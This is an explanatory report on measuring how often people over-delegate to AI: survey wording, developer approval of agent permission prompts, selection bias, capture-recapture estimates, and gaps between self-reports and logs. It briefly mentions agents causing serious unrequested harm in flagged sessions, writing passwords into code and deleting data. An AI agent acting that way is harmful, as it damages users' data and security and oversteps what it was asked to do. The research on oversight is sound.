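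### Polls by companies with something to sell

Resume Now's survey offered more useful answer options than the other two surveys of workers, because they distinguish people who always review AI output from people who do so selectively. It found that 35% of workers "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output before using it, a figure that combines the 18% who usually trust the output as it is with the 17% who review it only when something seems off. But people in the second group must at least glance at the output to notice that something seems off. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) covered the results in April under a headline saying that a third of workers "rarely" check, which is true of at most about half that number.

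Resume Now also doesn't say who answered the question. The four answers add up to 100%, but only 40% of the 1,012 respondents had used AI tools for work. If only those people answered, there were about 405 of them, and the 35% has a margin of error of about 5 points. If everyone answered, most were describing what they would do, and the 40% who "review it every time" would include many people who had never had AI output to review at work.

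HR Dive describes a poll that Connext Global, an outsourcing company, ran on the same survey platform a month later. Of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work, only 4% said they rarely do any follow-up work on the result. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 35%, because "follow-up work" includes editing, and people can edit without checking. Both companies also had a commercial interest. A résumé company gets free publicity from a surprising figure, and a company that supplies human staff benefits if AI seems to need them.

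The institutes' surveys deserve more weight than either poll, because they describe their methods in detail and Epoch AI publishes its data. Epoch AI put its question about editing to a very good sample. But the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about evaluation nearly two years ago, when AI systems and people's habits were different.

### The same people, asked in different words

The same people can give different answers when a question is worded differently. Of the 107 practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 51 (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, but when a later question asked about their attention to permissions, 75 (70.1%) said they pay close attention. So at least 24 people claimed close attention without claiming to read the requests carefully. Similarly, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, but only 25.2% said their attention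 was limited or had declined.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in open-ended answers. They asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and what one thing they would fix or add. Of the 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% answered the first by asking for limits on what the agent may do, and 12% answered the second that way. The second question allowed only one request, which may explain part of the gap.

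From October, the questions in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) cover the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and Epoch AI warns that changes in wording may affect comparisons with its earlier polls. The terms "evaluate", "review", "edit" and "do follow-up work" differ from each other far more than those two phrases do.

### Do some professions check less?

The University of Melbourne and KPMG compared employees in 18 industries, with between 527 and 3,415 people in each. After adjusting for how often people use AI, they found no differences between industries in complacent or inappropriate use. If people in health care skip checks as readily as people in the media, over-delegation is probably more common in health care, because a mistake there can injure someone.

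But the combined measure isn't precise enough to establish that, because it includes hiding the use of AI and uploading company documents as well as relying on output without evaluating it. The industry samples also weren't representative, and a hospital's receptionists may use AI for very different work than its doctors do.

Surveys of a single profession can include questions about specific tasks. Researchers can sample doctors and lawyers well because licensing bodies keep lists of them. There is no such list of programmers, so researchers have to recruit them wherever they can. The developer surveys therefore have more detailed questions than the surveys of workers in general, but weaker samples than Epoch AI's.

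### What developers approve without a close look

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of agent action, and 130 of the 203 developers (64%) said they often or very often approved at least one type without close review. The figures for individual types were lower, since each counts only some of those 130 developers, and ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

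The habit is also concentrated in some of the developers. Even if only 21% had approved each type without close review and the seven answers were unrelated, 81% would have done so for at least one type (1 − 0.79⁷). The actual figure is lower, at 64%, because the same people tend to approve several types.

Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% (64 of 105) often approved actions without a close look, compared with 67% (65 of 97) of the other developers. The gap is small and, with groups this size, could easily be due to chance.

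Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who weren't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more, but the odds were still 2.8 times as high in the aware group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8) after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

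This doesn't mean that warnings make people careless. Developers who approve freely may run into more problems themselves, since the list of concerning practices included agents writing passwords into code. People who admit to one thing in a survey may also be more willing to admit to another.

The 64% isn't a rate of over-delegation. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as "a reported habit, not as a mistake", because it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. Skipping close review is easier to defend for looking up documentation online than for opening a file of passwords. The survey also didn't cover standing rules, so a developer who has pre-approved nearly everything could truthfully say they rarely approve a request without close review.

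### From 583 submissions to 203

Wu and colleagues recruited most of their participants through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and offered $6 for a valid response. This produced 492 submissions. Another 91 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers then removed nearly two-thirds of the total:

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
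| All submissions | | 583 |
| Incomplete, duplicate, failed an attention check and similar | 122 | 461 |
| Finished in under 13 minutes | 251 | 210 |
| Suspicious on closer inspection | 7 | 203 |

Five of the first 122 identified themselves as bots or language models. All 251 fast submissions came from the social media group. The researchers kept 87% of the Prolific submissions and 25% of the others.

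Without this screening, answers from bots and people who only wanted the $6 might have skewed the result. But a real developer in a hurry could have finished in 12 minutes, half the pilot testers' median of 24. People who rush through a survey may also rush through permission prompts, so removing them could make the 64% too low.

By a rough calculation, if 50 of the 251 were real developers and 80% of them often approved actions without close review, including them would raise the figure only to 67% (170 of 253). At the extremes, if all 251 were real and gave the same answer, the figure would be 29% or 84%. The researchers also found similar patterns in the Prolific group, where the time limit excluded nobody.

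Screening can't correct for who chose to respond. About half of the 203 respondents used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code. In Anthropic's logs, experienced users turn on auto-approve more often, so a sample with this many regular users may overstate how freely developers in general approve actions. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 71%, which doesn't include the error from recruiting volunteers.

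### The reasons people give

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they decide whether to approve permission requests, before surveying a larger group. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, online communities and referrals, so the percentages are rough. The reasons participants gave are more useful, because they help distinguish over-delegation from sensible delegation.

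Some interviewees relaxed because they had put the agent in a closed-off environment where it could do little damage. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in such a setting. Other interviewees relaxed after the agent had performed well several times, and 31.8% of survey respondents reported the same. Both can be good reasons to check less, since a closed-off environment lowers the possible loss and past performance is evidence about the chance of an error.

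People also skip checks for reasons unrelated to how safe the action is. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read none of the code, tested that it ran and shipped it. A deadline makes it harder to spare time for each check, which can justify skipping one when little could go wrong, but it doesn't make the code safer. In the survey, 42.1% said that time, fatigue or too much information sometimes led them to skim or skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning.

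Familiarity is harder to judge as a reason for checking less. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests all looked similar. That is reasonable if the agent is repeating a harmless command, but a dangerous command can look much the same.

Larger surveys also suggest that pressure plays a role. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found that employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was moderate, at 0.31, and accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people (0.31² ≈ 0.10). The survey can't show whether strain leads people to skip checks or whether careless use of AI creates more strain.

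People also say they check more when more is at stake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 70.1% said they supervise more closely when the work is important or risky. If these reports are accurate, much of the checking people skip is on low-stakes actions.

Wu and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their survey included 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%.

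Both sets of answers could be accurate. A developer may check a deletion more carefully than a file search, but check both less carefully than a more cautious colleague does. In that case, how much checking a medical system gets depends more on which developer works on it than on the harm it could do. Asking the same developers about their most and least dangerous recent projects would show whether they check more when the risk is higher.

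## Selection biases: what makes over-delegation look more or less common

A survey leaves out the people who didn't answer it, and a court database leaves out the fake citations that no judge noticed. These gaps make the figures less precise, and if the missing cases differ systematically from the recorded ones, they also make the figures too high or too low, which is called selection bias.

The table groups the main biases by whether they make over-delegation look more or less common. Some are, strictly speaking, measurement errors rather than selection biases, since researchers have the right cases but misread them, but they affect the estimate in the same way.

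| Over-delegation looks | Because | A figure this affects |
|---|---|---|
| More common | Unusual accidents make the news | The 43 videos of drivers apparently asleep in moving Teslas |
| More common | Heavy users dominate counts of sessions or actions | One lockout every 760 Autopilot miles |
| More common | Researchers read approval of harmless actions as carelessness | The 97% approval rate for permission prompts |
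| More common | People check later, where the data don't show it | The 61.4% of agent-written pull requests with no recorded review |
| Less common | Nobody notices the error | The 56% of people who say AI led to mistakes in their work |
| Less common | Unchecked work happens to be right | The 220 federal cases with AI problems in one quarter |
| Less common | The parties settle, or correct the error quietly | The 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database |
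| Less common | People don't like to admit that they skip checks | The 42% of employees who at least sometimes rely on unevaluated AI output |
| Either | Volunteers differ from other people | The 64% of developers who often approve some actions without close review |
| Either | Only some users agree to share their data | Serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions |
| Either | The user base changes quickly | The fall in refused prompts from 7% to 3% |
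| Either | A company changes a default | The 25% of Claude Code sessions that started with prompts bypassed |
| Either | Companies choose what to publish | The paid testers' 13.6% catch rate |

News stories make over-delegation seem common to readers who judge by the examples they remember (the availability heuristic). But incident databases rely on the news, so their totals are too low. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, points out that these databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

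When all the likely biases in a figure run the same way, the figure is still useful as an upper or lower limit. For example, the number of court cases in which an unchecked brief was caught is a rough minimum for the number of unchecked briefs. We have no reason to expect biases that run in opposite directions to cancel out.

### Biases without a clear direction

Volunteers for a survey about AI agents may be enthusiasts who approve actions freely, or cautious people who worry about agents. Anthropic's figures on harm in flagged sessions cover only users who share their data with the company, who are also a mixed group. Firms with confidential work may refuse to share data, and their staff may be more careful than average or have more to lose.

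Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of bias in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories for a second set of records. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and the other 342 had 0.259, so the second request seems to have introduced little bias. But 2,884 people were eligible for the first donation, and the comparison doesn't cover the roughly 2,100 who never donated.

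When a product grows quickly, its usage figures can change even if no one's habits do. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and its longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the new users brought different kinds of work, and that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks. Either change could have shortened these stretches without anyone becoming more cautious.

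A figure also goes out of date quickly when the behavior it measures is spreading. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. By the time the company published the figure in August, the share was probably 55% or higher.

Changing a default setting, as Claude Code did when it switched to auto mode, can also make over-delegation look more or less common even if people's habits stay the same, because those who never open the settings menu get the new default.

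Companies also choose which figures to release, and what they want to show can change. Anthropic's February 2026 post, which argued for more autonomy, suggested that experienced users still supervise their agents. Its August post, which announced the switch to auto mode, suggested that many users approve prompts by reflex. Both could be true, since people may click through prompts and still interrupt an agent that goes wrong. But over-delegation looks less common in the first post than in the second, and outsiders can't see the figures Anthropic left out.

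### Counting sessions or counting users

Suppose that one user runs 90 sessions, all on auto-approve, and nine others run 10 sessions each and approve every action themselves.

| What is counted | On auto-approve | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| Users | 1 | 10 | 10% |

Half the sessions run on auto-approve, but only a tenth of users turn it on. Using the share of sessions to estimate the share of users who auto-approve would therefore give a figure five times too high.

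Counting sessions can also understate how many people auto-approve. If the heavy user approved each action manually and the other nine auto-approved everything, the share of sessions with auto-approval would still be 50%, but the share of users would be 90%. Counting sessions exaggerates the share of people who auto-approve only if heavy users do it more than others, as they seem to in Claude Code.

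Estimating how much damage agents will do requires the share of sessions, because each session is a chance for something to go wrong, while deciding how many people need training requires the share of users.

The gap is even larger in Sehgal and colleagues' data, which covers 408 people who use ChatGPT at least weekly and take part in paid research studies on Prolific. The researchers matched the times of ChatGPT messages with the times of 712,930 study submissions to find those in which ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer. Of the participants, 68.4% had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but only 1.0% of the submissions involved such use.

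Most of that use came from a few people. The top 21 people (5%) produced 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate falls from 1.0% to 0.4%. 13.5% of people had AI help on at least 2% of their submissions. These figures don't measure the rate of over-delegation, because some studies allow AI and the researchers usually didn't know each study's rules.

### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

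If two lists cover the same kind of case, researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are on neither. The method, capture–recapture, is common in biology. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, biologists catch and tag some animals, release them and later catch a second group. The share of the second group that has tags is an estimate of how much of the whole population they caught the first time.

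Let *n*₁ be the number of cases on the first list, *n*₂ the number on the second, *m* the number on both and *N* the unknown total. Then

*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

and rearranging gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In an invented example, tracker A lists 200 briefs with hallucinated citations, tracker B lists 150, and 50 are on both. Tracker A has a third of the briefs on B's list, so it probably has a third of all such briefs, and the total is about 600 (200 × 150 / 50). Together the lists contain 300 different briefs (200 + 150 − 50), so about 300 are on neither.

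This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a brief on one list is no more likely than the rest to be on the other. Trackers of court cases break this assumption when they copy from each other. Suppose B's editor adds 60 briefs from A's list that B had missed. B now has 210 briefs, 110 of them shared with A, and the estimate falls to 382 (200 × 210 / 110). The two lists still contain the same 300 briefs between them, but researchers would now think only 82 were missing. If B copied everything on A's list, the estimate would be exactly 300, and no briefs would seem to be missing.

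All 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample came from Charlotin's database, so the two sources are not independent. Anyone who used them as separate lists would find all 114 cases on both and conclude that Charlotin had missed no cases.

Even if trackers never copy from each other, an estimate based on the overlap between their lists can be too low if they search the same rulings. Suppose that people filed 3,000 briefs with hallucinated citations and judges mentioned 600 of them in rulings. Two editors searching those rulings independently could produce the lists in the example, with 200 and 150 briefs and 50 in common. The estimate of 600 would be right for the briefs mentioned in rulings but only a fifth of the total, because the other 2,400 could not appear on either list. Pfefferkorn, for example, left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court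 hadn't yet issued a written opinion.

Both problems make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. As a result, over-delegation looks less common than it is, and the trackers look too complete. Well-known cases have the same effect, since a case with a large fine or a famous law firm is likely to appear on every list.

The estimate can also be too high. If one tracker concentrated on federal courts and the other on state courts, they would share few cases even if each was nearly complete for its own courts. Failing to recognize the same case on both lists also inflates the estimate. In aviation, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) reports that three countries' authorities may file a single crash under three different identifiers.

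Kolomiiets combined accident records from 128 sources and planned to use capture–recapture, comparing the collection with two worldwide accident lists to estimate how many accidents were missing. But by then the collection included both lists, so any overlap would have come from copying, and Kolomiiets dropped the estimate. More complex statistical models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but not for one list that is part of another.

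The main AI incident databases, the AI Incident Database (1,460 incidents in early 2026) and the OECD's monitor (9,218), would also be a poor pair. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that both probably draw on many of the same news sources.

Several separate reporting systems are a better starting point. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses records from more than one system to estimate how many fatal incidents all of them missed in each period or region.

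For court filings, a random audit would make a good second list, because the auditors would pick briefs without regard to whether a tracker had listed them. But an audit of 1,000 briefs would be too small. If it found 26 with hallucinated citations, as in the earlier example, and a tracker had listed a tenth of all such briefs, only two or three would be on both lists. The estimated total would be 50% higher with two matches than with three.

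### What people report and what logs record

Surveys about checking are useful only if people describe their own behavior accurately. Several studies have compared what people say about their use of AI with records of what they did.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analyzed 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude. They focused on personal questions and separated requests to be told what to think or do from requests for help working something out. Before uploading their histories, the participants ranked eight kinds of use by how often they thought they did each.

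Participants ranked asking the AI to make a decision as their fourth most frequent use, but it was the most frequent in their messages. Asking for help in weighing up a question was second-to-last in their messages, though they had ranked it second. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent use, compared with about six or seven expected from random guessing among the eight kinds of use.

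An AI model sorted the messages and may have distinguished the eight kinds differently than the participants would have. Of the 52 participants, 51 accepted the results as accurate, but they had just seen the analysis and may have been inclined to believe it. The sample was also unusual, because 932 people started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a similar gap in a more controlled setting. They gave one group of students a ChatGPT account to use while learning about a topic and writing an essay. About a week later, they asked the students what they had used AI for.

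| Use of AI | Share of students in the logs | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

The reported share is about 40% too low for drafting and editing, but only 18% too low for explanations. The students had explicit permission to use AI, so they had no rule-breaking to hide. Some may have forgotten, or may not have counted a quick request for a paragraph as drafting. An AI model sorted these conversations too.

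People also underestimate their future use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at an American college and found that their answers broadly agreed with two collections of chat logs from other students. But the comparison was mainly about which uses are most common, and that ranking would stay the same even if students understated every use by a third.

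People's mistakes about their own behavior can make it look worse as well as better. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research in which Facebook users overestimated how long they spent on the site and underestimated how often they visited it.

None of these studies measured whether people check AI output, so applying them to surveys about checking requires a further assumption. If employees understate their reliance on unevaluated output by the same proportion as the students understated drafting, the 42% who say they rely on it at least sometimes would become about 72% (42% × 29 / 17). The true correction could be much smaller or larger.

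People may also believe they check well when they don't. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure skill with AI, reports that people's ratings of their own skill match their test results only to a limited extent. A software company could test this by asking users how carefully they read permission prompts, then comparing their answers with how long each prompt stayed on the screen.

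### Embarrassment or forgetting?

People sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pervasive threat to survey data. The bias could be substantial for AI, since *Underreporting of AI use* reports that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points.

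In that study, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own and other students' use of AI. People may answer more honestly about others because the answer doesn't reflect on themselves. Imas says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the share of students who use AI was almost 90% when the question was about others. The median answer was that others use it four to five days a week, while the most common answer about students' own use was zero to one day.

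Students' estimates of how many of their peers use AI were about 30 points higher than the share who said they used it themselves. KQED, a public broadcaster, points out that students could be understating their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both, so the gap doesn't measure how many students lied. A student might overestimate, for example, after noticing classmates with ChatGPT open in the library but not those working without it.

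Sehgal and colleagues used a list experiment, which doesn't depend on guesses about other people. Everyone sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some people get a list of harmless statements, and others get the same list plus the sensitive one. If the average is 1.20 for the first group and 1.34 for the second, about 14% of people must have counted the sensitive statement, although nobody can tell who they were.

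The sensitive statement in the list experiment was that the participant had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The experiment estimated that 14.2% had done so (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 18.7%). When the researchers asked other participants directly, 11.3% said they had. The difference could be due to chance, so it is not clear evidence that people hid their AI use.

Both figures are still far below the 68.4% in the logs. The logs come only from people who use ChatGPT every week, but about 63% of the survey group also used it weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the people in the logs, and no other respondent had ever used AI on a study, the true share in the survey would be about 43% (0.63 × 0.684).

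Forgetting may explain more of this gap than embarrassment does. The people in the logs averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who asked ChatGPT one question during one of them could forget it. The 68.4% may also be too high. An AI model decided whether ChatGPT had contributed to a submission, and it agreed with a human on 88 of 100 test cases. A single wrong label could count someone who never used AI on a study as someone who had.

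Embarrassment may affect survey answers about checking AI output at work more than it affected answers on Prolific. A lawyer who reports filing citations unread is admitting to a breach of professional duty, even in an anonymous survey. Researchers could test this by including the statement "I sent AI output to a client last month without reading it" in a list experiment and comparing the result with that of a direct question.

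### Under-reporting in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals and airlines have recorded their mistakes for decades, so their experience gives some idea of how much a newer system for recording AI incidents might miss. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took cases in which its own investigators had found that a hospital harmed a patient, and asked the hospitals whether they had recorded those cases.

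According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the answers covered 266 harmful events from October 2018. The hospitals' systems had missed 49% of them, and for another 16% the inspector general couldn't tell whether they had. The detection rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and recording wasn't standard practice for 18%. Users of AI agents may make similar judgments. A developer whose agent deletes a file may not think of it as an incident if there is a copy.

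Hospitals also record harm events that they don't report to the authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined the 94 events that hospitals had recorded. The rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to federal or state authorities, and they reported five. A researcher who had only the authorities' records would have seen very little of the harm.

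Changes in recording can also look like changes in safety. According to TechTarget, the inspector general's 2012 report found that hospitals missed 86% of harmful events. If the amount of harm had stayed the same while hospitals went from recording 14 of every 100 harmful events to recording between 35 and 51, the number of recorded events would have grown to between 2.5 and 3.6 times its earlier level. Someone who looked only at the records would have thought that hospitals were becoming much more dangerous.

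Aviation has stricter rules than most industries, but its records also have gaps. Kolomiiets cites a count of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, only 57% of which led to a published final report. Reporting of less serious events depends more on the people involved. Kolomiiets also cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece gave fear of blame, stigma and career damage as reasons for not reporting. An employee who let an AI agent delete a customer's data has the same reasons to keep quiet, and often has no duty to tell anyone outside the company.

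News coverage and reporting habits also change over time. Between 1996 and 2017, news attention per fatal air accident rose even as accidents became rarer, so a list built from press reports would have become more complete and could have hidden part of the decline in accidents. In US commercial aviation, voluntary safety reports tend to increase after accidents. If developers behave like pilots, a widely reported database deletion will lead them to report smaller failures that they would previously have fixed without reporting, even if agents and their users have not become more careless.
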